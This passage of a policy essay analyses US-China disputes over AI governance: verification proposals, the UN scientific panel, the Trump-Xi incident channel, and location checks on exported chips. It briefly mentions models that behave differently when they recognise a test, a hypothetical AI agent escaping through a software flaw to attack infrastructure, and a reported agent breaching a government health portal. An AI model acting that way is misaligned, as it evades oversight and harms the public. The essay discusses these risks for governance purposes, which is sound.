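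The main example is Mythos, a powerful model that Anthropic offered to selected institutions in April 2026 and to a wider public later, after adding safeguards. Dong argues that judgments such as classifying Mythos as potentially catastrophic rely mostly on standards that American institutions wrote for American products. When a model is then certified as safe to release, outsiders can hardly tell whether the developer assessed it alone or with those institutions. Access is also selective, and in Dong's view it follows geopolitical camps more closely than safety records. Terms such as "responsible scaling" and "frontier threshold" therefore also serve as industrial policy, by shielding favoured companies, controlling entry to markets and giving export controls "a respectable name".

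Anthropic's statements support the point about access. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company, told the United States Senate that it does not allow access to its models from restricted regions such as China. Since September 2025 it has also refused access to companies anywhere in the world whose controlling owners are based in those regions. The rule depends on location and ownership, so a Chinese company cannot qualify even with an excellent safety record. In a paper on how the rivalry might look in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and can shape the rules and norms that govern it, which clearly supports the link Dong draws between technological leadership and the power to write rules.

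But a political restriction may also make people safer. A model that finds flaws in software can help attackers as well as defenders, so an American company has reason to keep it from organisations that a rival government could command. Dong partly concedes this, writing that when the same words describe a real risk and justify shutting out a competitor, people struggle to tell the two purposes apart. The article explains why a Chinese company would find an American safety certificate unconvincing, though it does not establish that the restrictions on Mythos were mainly commercial.

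Dong also writes that Beijing sees an evaluation system designed around closed American models as inseparable from American business interests, while Washington finds little reassurance in a Chinese safety pledge that no outsider can check, and that each position hardens the other. Dong thinks cooperation should come before trust, not after it as many people suggest, because Cold War arms control used seismic stations, satellites and inspections so that neither side had to rely on the other's good intentions.

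For AI, Dong proposes that third parties check each model for dangerous abilities, such as writing attack code or deceiving people, before its developer releases it, using tests that others can repeat. After release, the system would keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. Cryptography could prove some of these facts to an outsider without revealing the model's weights or training data. Scientists from China, the United States, Europe, Singapore and elsewhere would decide together what to test and what evidence to require. Dong thinks a single certificate would be inadequate because models change quickly and may behave differently when they recognise a test, so verification would have to be "continuous, independent and jointly designed".

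These proposals address two of governments' objections. Joint design gives China a part in writing the rules, and cryptographic proof would protect both sides' secrets. Independent testers might also reduce the fear of intrusion, though Khrushchev's remark that no person is neutral would apply to them too.

Records from a known system still cannot reveal one that a developer has trained in secret. Dong also names no Chinese developer that would submit to these tests first, and an American reader might reasonably wait for a named developer before treating the article as an offer. Even so, Dong accepts the principle that rivals should check each other's most capable systems, which neither ministry did in its reported replies to Amodei.

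### Open models and shared terms

In *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, Fu Ying (2025), a former Chinese vice-foreign minister, divides Chinese concern about AI safety into problems with present-day applications and risks from future systems, then adds geopolitical interference as a third level. She argues that American efforts to block China's technological progress have damaged the atmosphere for cooperation. In 2019 she told Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state, that machines were more likely to gain the upper hand if countries used advanced AI against each other.

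Fu's disagreement with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio shows how a technical rule can look like a trade barrier. At an event in Paris in February 2025, Bengio worried that criminals or others could misuse open-source models. Fu replied that openness lets people find and fix weaknesses sooner, and Bengio agreed that it makes problems easier to identify. Both arguments are reasonable. Chinese companies mostly favour open models while the leading American companies keep theirs closed, so a strict rule against releasing dangerous models openly would restrict China more, even if the rule's only purpose were safety.

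Xiao Qian's own writing is gentler than the remark in the *Global Times*. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao (2026) argues that talk of "winning the AI race" leaves politicians less room to cooperate on dangers that cross borders. A government might also mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack. Xiao suggests more talks between experts, better communication about serious incidents, joint discussion of safety testing, and confidence-building measures for military AI and cyber operations. Only the testing proposal comes close to outside checks on a company's models, and it involves discussion rather than access.

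Xiao adds that Chinese and American experts have kept up unofficial talks for several years, on subjects including loss of control, biological risks and the meaning of technical terms. Chen's inclusion of ideological security suggests that terminology matters. If two governments promise to report "serious AI incidents", one may have in mind a system that escaped from a laboratory and the other a chatbot that spreads subversion.

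Some Americans also want to start with definitions. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) recommended that the two governments use their September dialogue to establish a way to define urgent safety concerns. They could agree on a definition without revealing a secret or slowing a project, but it would give neither side any evidence of what the other was doing.

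### What China has signed and founded

China's conduct should help show whether its officials dislike limits on AI in general or only those written by foreigners. The table lists China's main steps in international AI governance before the dispute over Amodei's essay.

| Date | What China did | Who led | What it involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Issued the Global AI Governance Initiative | China | Principles, including support for risk testing |
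| November 2023 | Signed the Bletchley Declaration | Britain | Recognition of serious risks and a promise to cooperate |
| May 2024 | Attended the Seoul summit but did not sign its ministerial statement | South Korea and Britain | Work towards shared thresholds for severe risks |
| July 2024 | Led a United Nations resolution | China | Help for countries building up their AI capacity |
| February 2025 | Presented its counterpart to the AI safety institutes | China | Research and exchanges with foreign institutes |
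| July 2025 | Proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization | China | A new international body, probably in Shanghai |

China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which counts against the idea that it rejects whatever Western governments write. Britain hosted that summit, the United States also signed, and the declaration acknowledged that advanced AI might cause catastrophic harm and escape human control. But the declaration did not commit its signatories to admit inspectors or limit training runs. Six months later, governments at the Seoul summit agreed to work on specific risk thresholds, and China did not sign. It may have objected to the content or to the other signatories, and its decision not to sign is not enough to show which.

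Fu presents the China AI Safety and Development Association as China's equivalent of other countries' AI safety institutes. Ten governments and blocs, including the United States, Britain and the European Union, formed an international network of such institutes in November 2024 without China. The association, which the Chinese government supported, appeared about three months later. It gave foreign institutes a partner they needed in China, though the timing could also suggest that it was meant as a substitute for the network. Fu describes the association as a network open to government departments, research institutions and companies, so it does not closely resemble an inspectorate.

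The proposed World AI Cooperation Organization is a clearer case of substitution. It would require China to give up little sovereignty and could bring it other benefits. Xi has called for a framework for AI governance among the countries of the Global South, while promoting China as a pioneer of open-source AI. *China's AI Strategy*, by the Chinese scholar Di, recommends state subsidies, financial support and diplomatic pressure to persuade as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI. An organisation that taught poorer countries to use the technology could easily further that goal. But Di does not speak for the government, and a new body could both spread Chinese products and reduce real risks.

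China's support for the United Nations is likewise consistent with both a sincere objection to exclusion and a calculation about where China would win. Fu notes that over 140 countries backed the 2024 resolution, and China later voted for the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. China can expect more sympathy in a body where every state has a vote than in a group of democracies led by the United States.

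Domestic rules may be better evidence of what Chinese officials fear, because they apply to China's own developers. In 2024 a Chinese standards committee published a safety framework that listed AI escaping human control among future risks. Tom's Hardware reports that the national standards agency and the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet, have similarly warned that developers must monitor the technology because it may go beyond human control. Officials publish such documents partly for foreign readers, but they would have little reason to warn Chinese companies about a danger they considered an American invention. These warnings suggest that Beijing sees some value in restraint, though it may still want to prevent accidents without foreign help.

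In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) offer an explanation in which foreign proposals matter little. They argue that Chinese leaders loosen control and pursue growth when they feel technologically weak, then reassert control when they feel strong. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, officials gave companies more freedom to catch up. The success of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 restored the leaders' confidence, which favored tighter control, but the economy remained weak, which favored growth. The two had not conflicted in this way since 2017. If Singer and Sheehan are right, an American proposal might fail, however politely worded, because it came when Beijing wanted growth, and new Chinese limits might coincide with a rude proposal without being a response to it.

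### Fear of containment or reluctance to accept limits

Americans can reply that Beijing complains of hegemony because it does not want to slow down. None of the steps in the table made a Chinese developer give up a model or open a data centre to foreign inspectors. China is also six or seven months behind, which gives it an obvious reason to keep going. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and therefore wants the United States to be ready to threaten it with throttling. On this view, R in the earlier inequality (what China would lose by restraining itself) would be too high for a change of sponsor or tone to help.

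The evidence so far strongly supports this reply, but it does not show that the charge of containment is a pretext. Amodei openly asked for the controls that would keep China behind, so Chinese officials who object to a lasting disadvantage are defending an interest and describing the proposal accurately. The charge would be a pretext if they planned to refuse a fair offer too, and nobody had tested that by September 2026.

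The dispute is therefore weaker evidence of reactive devaluation than the missile survey, which changed only the name on the plan. Amodei's plan had an American author, terms that favoured the United States and hostile language about China, and any one of these might have provoked the ministries. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to a Singapore newspaper, Falcucci blames the language. He thinks it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei called it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger", even if the case for export controls is sound. He may be right, but the chip ban would have remained even if the language had been milder.

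A fairer test would be to offer China equal limits. The two governments might cap their largest training runs at the same size, and Washington might relax some chip controls as inspectors confirmed that both were complying. If Beijing accepted, the terms of earlier proposals had probably been the obstacle. If it refused and still complained of hegemony, the sceptics' case would be much stronger. Fear for military or commercial secrets could also explain a refusal, so negotiators would need to offer managed access before concluding that the sceptics were right. The risk for Washington is that an equal cap could let China catch up.

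Dong's proposal allows an easier experiment. Chinese and American scientists could design one set of tests, and the Chinese government could say whether it would let an American, Singaporean or mixed team run them on a leading Chinese model. Its answers would help show whether it distrusts the sponsor or dislikes being tested at all. The World AI Cooperation Organization could supply similar evidence if its members wrote safety rules, because China could no longer say that others had written them. If those rules bound Chinese developers and admitted independent testers, it would be hard to argue that China was trying to escape limits.

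Decisions inside China would also be useful evidence. If regulators delayed a profitable Chinese model because they feared losing control of it, they would be accepting an economic loss that no foreigner had demanded. Records of private meetings would help too, but outsiders may wait decades for them.

Later in September 2026, the United States announced an incident channel and a dialogue on AI with China, so the ministries' anger at Amodei had not led Beijing to refuse all cooperation with Washington. China could accept incident notices whether it feared containment or simply wanted to keep building AI, because they require little access and do not change the gap between the two countries.

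## The United States and AI governance led by the United Nations

American officials also object to foreign-led AI governance, mainly by the United Nations, whose members have created a scientific panel on AI and a forum called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The United States opposes both, although neither can inspect a laboratory or bind a government. Yet in September 2026, three days after President Trump denounced international control of AI in a speech at the UN, his administration announced a dialogue with China on AI risks.

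### What the panel may do

The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, they will publish an annual report that draws together existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The panel has no power to enter a data centre, test an unreleased model or make a company hand over records, so its members will learn about an American laboratory only what someone has already published or chooses to tell them.

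In the earlier inequality, such a panel hardly raises L, the loss from leaked information. R is zero for now because the panel asks nobody for restraint. The remaining term is S, because the panel can still judge a country's conduct in a scientific report. If it concluded that American companies tested their models too little before release, governments that wanted stricter rules could cite that finding for years.

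The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, recommended the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates reviewed by three UN bodies. The Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* reports that two of them are American professors and two are Chinese experts. Guterres said the panel would let every state discuss AI "on an equal footing", whatever its technological capacity.

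### From consensus to a vote

The General Assembly, in which all 193 UN members have a vote, adopted the panel's founding resolution by consensus in August 2025. At the same meeting, the United States called for a vote on an unrelated text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics. It cast the only vote against that text, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The American delegation was willing to oppose a text alone that day, but it let the AI resolution pass without a vote. This does not prove that it approved of the panel, because governments sometimes let a text pass to avoid a dispute.

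On 12 February 2026, when the Assembly met to appoint the panel's members, the United States asked for a vote. It lost by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay voting alongside it. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 countries did not vote. The American representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid.

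The Trump administration was in office both times, so a change of government does not explain the reversal. The American delegation objected to the panel "as currently constituted" and complained that the UN had chosen its members without transparency. It could not have made that complaint in August 2025, when the panel had no members. But the charge of overreach applied equally then, since the panel's task was the same. Perhaps American officials had a vague worry that became specific once they saw the list of names, or American policy hardened in the meantime.

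Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission, also objected to intrusion. She said the United States would not "cede authority over AI" to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence to impose their vision of "controlled surveillance societies". Some influence of this kind is possible, because member states pressure UN officials and nominate experts. But the experts on this panel would only help write a report, and would have no authority over AI that such regimes could take over.

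Ukraine had a similar worry but still supported the panel. It abstained because it objected to one member, the Russian expert Andrei Neznamov, over what it described as close links to Russian state institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. Britain asked the members to agree on how they would use evidence and settle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. Changes like these could resolve complaints about the panel's membership or procedures, but not Lovelace's broader objection that AI governance is "not a matter for the U.N. to dictate".

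The Assembly also appointed an American, Paul Hanna, to the UN's Joint Inspection Unit that day without a vote. The unit inspects and investigates the UN's own agencies, and the United States evidently does not object to that.

### Kratsios in Delhi

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, set out the American case more fully later that month at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley. He said the United States "totally" rejects global governance of AI (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He argued that governance must be local because it should serve the needs of particular people, and complained that the Global Dialogue kept up "a general atmosphere of fear".

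Kratsios thought central control of AI was dangerous because officials who gained power over it in the name of safety might use it for tyranny. That is a serious argument against a world regulator, but a weak one against a panel that summarises research. He also argued that safety rules protect established companies and keep developing countries out of the AI economy. The cost of complying with rules does fall harder on small firms, as opponents of the Chemical Weapons Convention pointed out in 1997, but this is true of national rules as well as international ones.

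Kratsios offered American technology as the alternative. He told other governments that "real AI sovereignty" meant owning and using the best systems available, without waiting until they could build everything themselves. American agencies would help finance purchases, and a branch of the Peace Corps would send technical volunteers. Another programme would fit local companies' products into the American systems on sale. He reminded his hosts that Trump had repealed the previous administration's export rule, which had put India in a second tier of partners.

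This offer meets a real need. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) argues that most countries could not feasibly build every layer of AI technology, from chips to models, themselves. But a country that buys American chips also depends on American export policy, in which it has no vote. That policy can change between administrations, as it did when one wrote the repealed rule and the next withdrew it. Kratsios promised that infrastructure built by American companies would belong to the buyer, but that does not guarantee that Washington will keep supplying it.

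At the same summit, the United States joined 91 countries and international organisations in endorsing India's Delhi Declaration, as did China, the European Union and the rest of the G7. The United States had refused to sign the statement from the previous summit, in Paris. The new declaration was mostly about spreading the benefits of AI and referred to "voluntary" and "non-binding" cooperation. Brookings infers that the United States may accept non-binding commitments while opposing binding rules and new governing bodies.

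Neither the voluntary declaration nor the UN panel's reports are binding, so legal force alone cannot explain the American choices. One difference is that governments judge for themselves whether they are living up to the declaration, whereas the panel's members will publish judgments that Washington cannot edit. The subjects also differ, and a declaration about adopting AI suits a government that wants to export it, while a yearly report on risks may not.

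### The "globalist scheme" speech and the deal with China

Trump took the same position at the General Assembly on 22 September 2026, saying that the United States totally rejected any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI. According to Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address*, he compared people who warn about AI to those who had warned about global warming. He also announced that his government would now call the technology "super intelligence". Guterres, in his own speech, urged the United States and China to start talking, as Washington and Moscow did during the Cold War.

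American companies did not all share the president's view. On 23 September, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council at a session France organised on malicious use of AI and loss of control. According to Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, the other invited speakers included Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the panel that the United States had voted against.

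In May, after Trump visited Beijing, China said the two countries would pursue a dialogue on AI, but little had come of it by mid-September. Late on 25 September, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced that the two countries had established a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. They also agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel.

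The Chinese government welcomed the dialogue. According to its account of the talks, cited in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi told Trump that they could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. Kratsios was more guarded, writing on X that dialogue could not be allowed to "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). In his view, then, Trump could consistently reject the UN's role and make a deal with China in the same week, as long as the deal was limited to dialogue.

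### What an incident channel needs

The White House did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, that one likely trigger would be an AI agent that gained unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings, also interviewed by VOA, expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

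According to Triolo, this would first require each government to make its leading companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they notify each other, and they would probably need technical staff to handle this. A deal with China would therefore give leading American companies a new reporting duty at home, even though Chinese officials would have no authority over them.

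Triolo also warned that how long the channel lasted would depend on how it protected sensitive information. Suppose an American AI agent escapes through an unknown flaw in common software and reaches computers in China. A warning that identifies the flaw would help Chinese engineers stop the agent, but it would also give Chinese hackers a way into unpatched American systems. A vague warning would keep the flaw secret but be much less useful.

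The channel can prevent a misunderstanding, but it cannot verify what a government reports. If an escaped AI agent attacks a power grid, an early call may persuade the other government that nobody ordered the attack. But if Beijing reports nothing for a year, Washington cannot tell whether China had no serious incidents, missed some or hid some.

A channel between two countries also leaves out all the others. VOA mentions that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for health data. Even if the channel between China and the United States worked perfectly, neither country would have to warn Australia about the next case.

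### The Shenzhen meeting

In November 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the United States and China were still establishing their channel for dialogue on AI. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, he also expected them to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. This exchange would let each country learn how the other tests its models, but not test those models itself.

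Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for their third summit of the year. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in data centres abroad. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough at the summit. Americans speaking to journalists afterwards made the clearest claims about AI. The table shows the basis for each part of the relationship so far.

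| Subject | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on AI | September 2026 | Announcements by both governments |
| Incident channel | September 2026 | Announcements by both governments, but unfinished in November |
| Exchange of testing practices | November 2026 | A speech by Bessent, who "expected" it |
| Human involvement in military decisions | November 2026 | Bessent's television interview |
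| "Joint guardrails" | November 2026 | Trump's remarks to reporters |

In the Chinese written account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for more communication and coordination on AI safety risks and says that the technology must always remain under human control. The account contains nothing about military decisions or guardrails. It still uses the term "artificial intelligence", although the White House had said in September that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence".

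Bessent described a more specific agreement on the American channel CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. It also quotes him as saying that no "major military operation" should start without a human. These two versions differ widely, because software that chose targets without human involvement during a small skirmish would break the first rule but might not break the second.

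The understanding on military AI is known only from an oral account, as VOA found no mention of it in the written statements released after the talks. That week, the leaders did issue a written declaration with Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, as Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports. Bessent may have described the conversation accurately, but China has not published a promise that anyone could hold it to.

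Even a written version would be hard to check. To confirm that a human had made a decision, an inspector would need access to military command software and its records, and few armed forces would allow that. The word "involved" is also weak, because it covers an officer who approves every recommendation within seconds and has little control. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, told VOA that without clearly defined limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

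Trump made the other oral claim on 20 November, when he told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China. Trump did not say what the guardrails would be or when they would apply. In Shenzhen that week, he had still opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

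One possible reason for the change is that the danger seemed greater than before. KJZZ connects the change to growing technology outages in the United States, which had led Trump to replace the White House's cyber director. A greater perceived danger would raise V, the value of restraint by others, in the inequality. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

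### Intrusion, verification and the American lead

American officials have given several reasons for keeping AI out of international hands, and the reasons do not all apply to the same proposals. Lovelace's intrusion objection concerns who runs a body. An objection about control is easier to reconcile with the deal with China than one mainly about contact with authoritarian governments, because Beijing could learn more about American weaknesses from an incident notice than from a summary of published research. In talks between two countries, nothing happens without American consent, whereas in the General Assembly the United States has one vote in 193.

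Other American choices fit this explanation. According to Brookings, the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, still convenes the international network of AI safety institutes. Lovelace herself promised support for "like-minded nations working together". Washington seems to accept foreign partners on AI when it leads or has a veto, and to fear losing sovereignty mostly when it can be outvoted.

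David Sacks, one of Trump's main advisers on AI, made a different argument in September 2026. He said that China had already rejected a slowdown and that nobody could check whether it kept any commitment it made. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he told Fox News, according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). This objection about verification is relevant to a treaty that limits training runs, but not to the UN panel, which asks China for no commitment that would need verifying.

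Sacks's claim is also too sweeping, because large training clusters are hard to hide. His case is stronger for small or secret sites. When Donald Mahley rejected the biological weapons protocol in 2001, he could at least say that American officials had assessed the most intrusive inspections physically possible. A claim that AI agreements are impossible to verify should rest on a similar assessment.

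The two objections also conflict, because adding inspectors to resolve doubts about compliance would increase fears of intrusion. An administration that insists on both objections therefore rules out a verified agreement, whatever China offers.

A third motive is the wish to stay ahead. Sacks also said that the United States should not "hand the whole ball game to China", a concern about the race that would remain even if verification were perfect. Trump said in November that "whoever wins SI wins". Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. In the inequality, this motive corresponds to R, the loss from restraining oneself.

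The UN panel does not threaten that lead directly, so R explains the American vote only if officials expect the panel to grow into a stronger body. R better explains why Washington accepted an incident channel but no limits on development. Cui Fan, an economist at a university in Beijing, told the *Global Times* that the United States seemed to want the two countries to manage risks jointly while it kept its technological advantage. If the joint guardrails also slowed American companies, that would count against this reading. Before the September summit, a social media account linked to Chinese state media wrote that substantive talks could begin only after the United States showed that safety rules applied equally to its own companies.

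### Countries that want a vote

The Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries that often speaks at the UN together with China, supports the panel mainly to gain a say in AI governance and practical help, rather than to have anyone inspected. When the Assembly adopted the founding resolution, Iraq's delegate spoke for the group and called the full inclusion of developing countries in shaping AI governance "key". He wanted practical help for countries with little AI capacity and stressed the principles of sovereignty, equity and transparency. In February, Uruguay repeated the demand for inclusion on the group's behalf and regretted the call for a vote. Paraguay, a member of the group, voted with the United States.

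The Group of 77 objects to being excluded. Foreign companies already sell AI in its member countries, and foreign governments decide which chips those countries may buy. Its members cannot avoid rules written abroad, and a UN body offers them some say in those rules. Kratsios and the Group of 77 both appeal to sovereignty, but he means freedom from an outside body's judgment, while the Group of 77 means taking part in decisions that will affect its members anyway.

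India used its summit to make a similar case. It was the first Global South country to host the series, which began in 2023 as a closed event about risks. India admitted 300,000 people, which a senior official said was meant to make the summit more democratic. The agenda moved from safety towards adoption and development, including AI for public services in India's 22 languages. Brookings links the shift to a widespread fear that economic and regulatory barriers, or systems built for other people's needs, would shut countries out.

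India had made a similar complaint about nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five nuclear powers, all of which had tested a bomb before 1967, and requires them only to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Its other members may not acquire nuclear weapons and must accept IAEA inspections. India called this discriminatory, refused to sign and tested a nuclear device in 1974. Taking part in the treaty negotiations had not been enough to win its support, because it objected to permanently unequal duties.

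India's later conduct supports that explanation. In 2008 it agreed to let the IAEA inspect the reactors it classed as civilian, in return for access to international nuclear trade, but kept its military reactors closed to inspectors. The inspectors came from the same agency as before, but the new terms no longer required India to give up its weapons. Because India also gained access to trade, the case cannot show how much of the change was about status and how much was about trade.

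European governments want international rules for a different reason. Shortly before Trump's speech, the leaders of more than 20 countries, most of them in Europe, called for binding safety measures for advanced AI because they feared that its development could outpace people's ability to control it. Neither the United States nor China signed, which is a serious weakness because they are the two countries whose restraint these governments most want.

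Supporters of international governance could disagree about its purpose. China urged the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", which appeals to countries that want more AI sooner. Governments that fear losing control of AI may want slower development. A panel that tries to satisfy both groups could produce reports too broad to be of much use to either. The panel would still give both groups a common set of facts to argue from, which is most of what its founders asked for.

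### Why the same panel looks intrusive and inclusive

A simple calculation shows how governments can agree about what the panel does today and still vote differently. Let v be the value of its reports to a government, and p the chance that it develops into a body with real power over AI. Let C be what that body would cost the government, with a negative number meaning a gain. The government should support the panel when

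v > p·C.

Suppose, as an invented example, that everyone puts p at 0.1. The United States has leading laboratories and its own testing centre, so it learns little from the reports and v is 1. It would lose 40 under strong international rules, so p·C is 4, and it votes no. A country with few AI researchers might value the reports at 6. It would gain 20 from rules that it could vote on and that mostly restrained others, so p·C is −2, and it votes yes. When Kratsios warns about "drift", he is in effect claiming that p is high.

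There are good reasons to think p is low, at least for binding rules. General Assembly resolutions on such matters are recommendations, and the United States can veto any binding decision by the Security Council. The panel is more likely to affect American companies indirectly, if other governments cite its reports when they write their own laws. American officials already complain about European rules for AI, so it is reasonable for them to worry about this. But voting against the panel did not reduce the risk, because the panel went ahead anyway, and the United States has less influence over how its members work than it might have had as a supporter.

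In a deal between Washington and Beijing, neither could be outvoted, and the deal could restrain the two countries with the most advanced AI. It could also repeat what India disliked about the nuclear treaty by reserving a technology for a few countries. If Trump and Xi agreed that only their two countries could train the largest models, they would need other governments to refuse data centres to anyone who broke the rule. Those governments would have had no part in writing it, and some would probably decline to enforce it.

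## Location checks on exported AI chips

A limit on training large AI models would be hard to enforce without knowing where the chips are. The United States is close to requiring chipmakers to track exported chips, but for a different reason. Smugglers have evaded its export controls on sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and Congress wants exported chips to be traceable. In July 2025, Chinese officials voiced alarm about this idea, asking the American chipmaker Nvidia to explain claims that its chips could be tracked and switched off from abroad.

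### How a chip can show where it is

The method that researchers favour begins with the chip's identity. Each advanced chip holds a secret key of its own. A server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a request, and the chip signs its reply with the key. The server checks the signature and times the exchange. Signals in fibre-optic cable travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can be no further away than

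D = 200 × T,

where T is the one-way travel time in milliseconds and D is the distance in kilometres.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the American research institute IAPS, works through an example with real connection times. A Japanese company buys a chip and installs it in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark server is in Osaka. The signal takes 4.665 milliseconds, so the chip is at most 933 kilometres from Osaka, which rules out China. If the company secretly resells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the signal takes 24.24 milliseconds and the limit rises to 4,848 kilometres. A circle of that size covers much of China, but it also covers all of Japan. The chip could still be in Japan on a slow or roundabout connection, so the long delay gives officials a reason to investigate but does not prove smuggling.

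A more cautious official might assume that the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, in case the owner had a faster link than ordinary cable. The limit for the Tokyo chip would then be about 1,400 kilometres, which reaches parts of China, so an honest owner would fail the test. After trying real connection times, IAPS thought this stricter rule might leave more than half of correctly located chips uncleared. More landmark servers would help, because a server near the chip gets a quicker reply.

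The landmark servers are fairly cheap. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) estimate that they would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, and that the software on the chips would cost under $1 million. But the check works only once the chip is running and connected, so it misses anything that happens during shipping or in a warehouse.

The check also doesn't show what the chip is being used for. A chip in Tokyo gives the same reply whether it is training a chatbot, detecting bank fraud or designing a weapon. The check doesn't identify the user either, since a Chinese company could rent the chip over the internet without moving it. Avellar and Grunewald treat location, user and use as separate problems. To check use, they suggest comparing a customer's stated purpose with its business records and auditing how much computing power cloud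 companies supply to each client.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and eight members of the House of Representatives from both parties introduced their version on 15 May. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, Cotton's bill would give exporters 180 days to equip advanced chips with location checks and require them to report chips that went astray or showed signs of tampering. A later phase would add stronger "secondary" protections. A press report relayed in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand for Backdoors in AI Chips* described the bill as leaving open the possibility of remote kill switches.

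The U.S. House of Representatives' July 2025 draft of the *Chip Security Act* (2025) opened by declaring that American technology should be "the foundation for the global ecosystem of artificial intelligence". A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Congress wanted other countries to depend on American chips and wanted to know where those chips were.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of Super Micro, an American server maker, with diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, he and two others allegedly deceived inspectors with dummy servers that carried the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One of the accused allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.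 The case gave supporters of the bill an argument for building location checks into the chips themselves.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, criticized the requirements as untested and possibly unworkable. But Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the bill, later said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not confirm Foster's account.

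Supporters then added the measure to the annual defence bill. By November 2026 it was in the Senate's version, and the Trump administration had discussed the text with lawmakers but had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Support grew that month because of a criminal investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore customer of Nvidia suspected of smuggling chips to China. Megaspeed says it obeys the export rules. The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs* reports that on 3 December the sponsors got the consent of the last lawmaker they needed to include the measure in the final defence package. Congress still had to pass the package, as it has every year for half a century.

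The current text lets companies use site inspections, sworn declarations or signals from the chip, so they could comply without adding anything to the hardware. Infobae, relaying *MIT Technology Review*, describes the signals as the hardest option to evade and cites a September 2026 finding that they are also the cheapest. Many companies would therefore probably choose them.

### The summons over the H20

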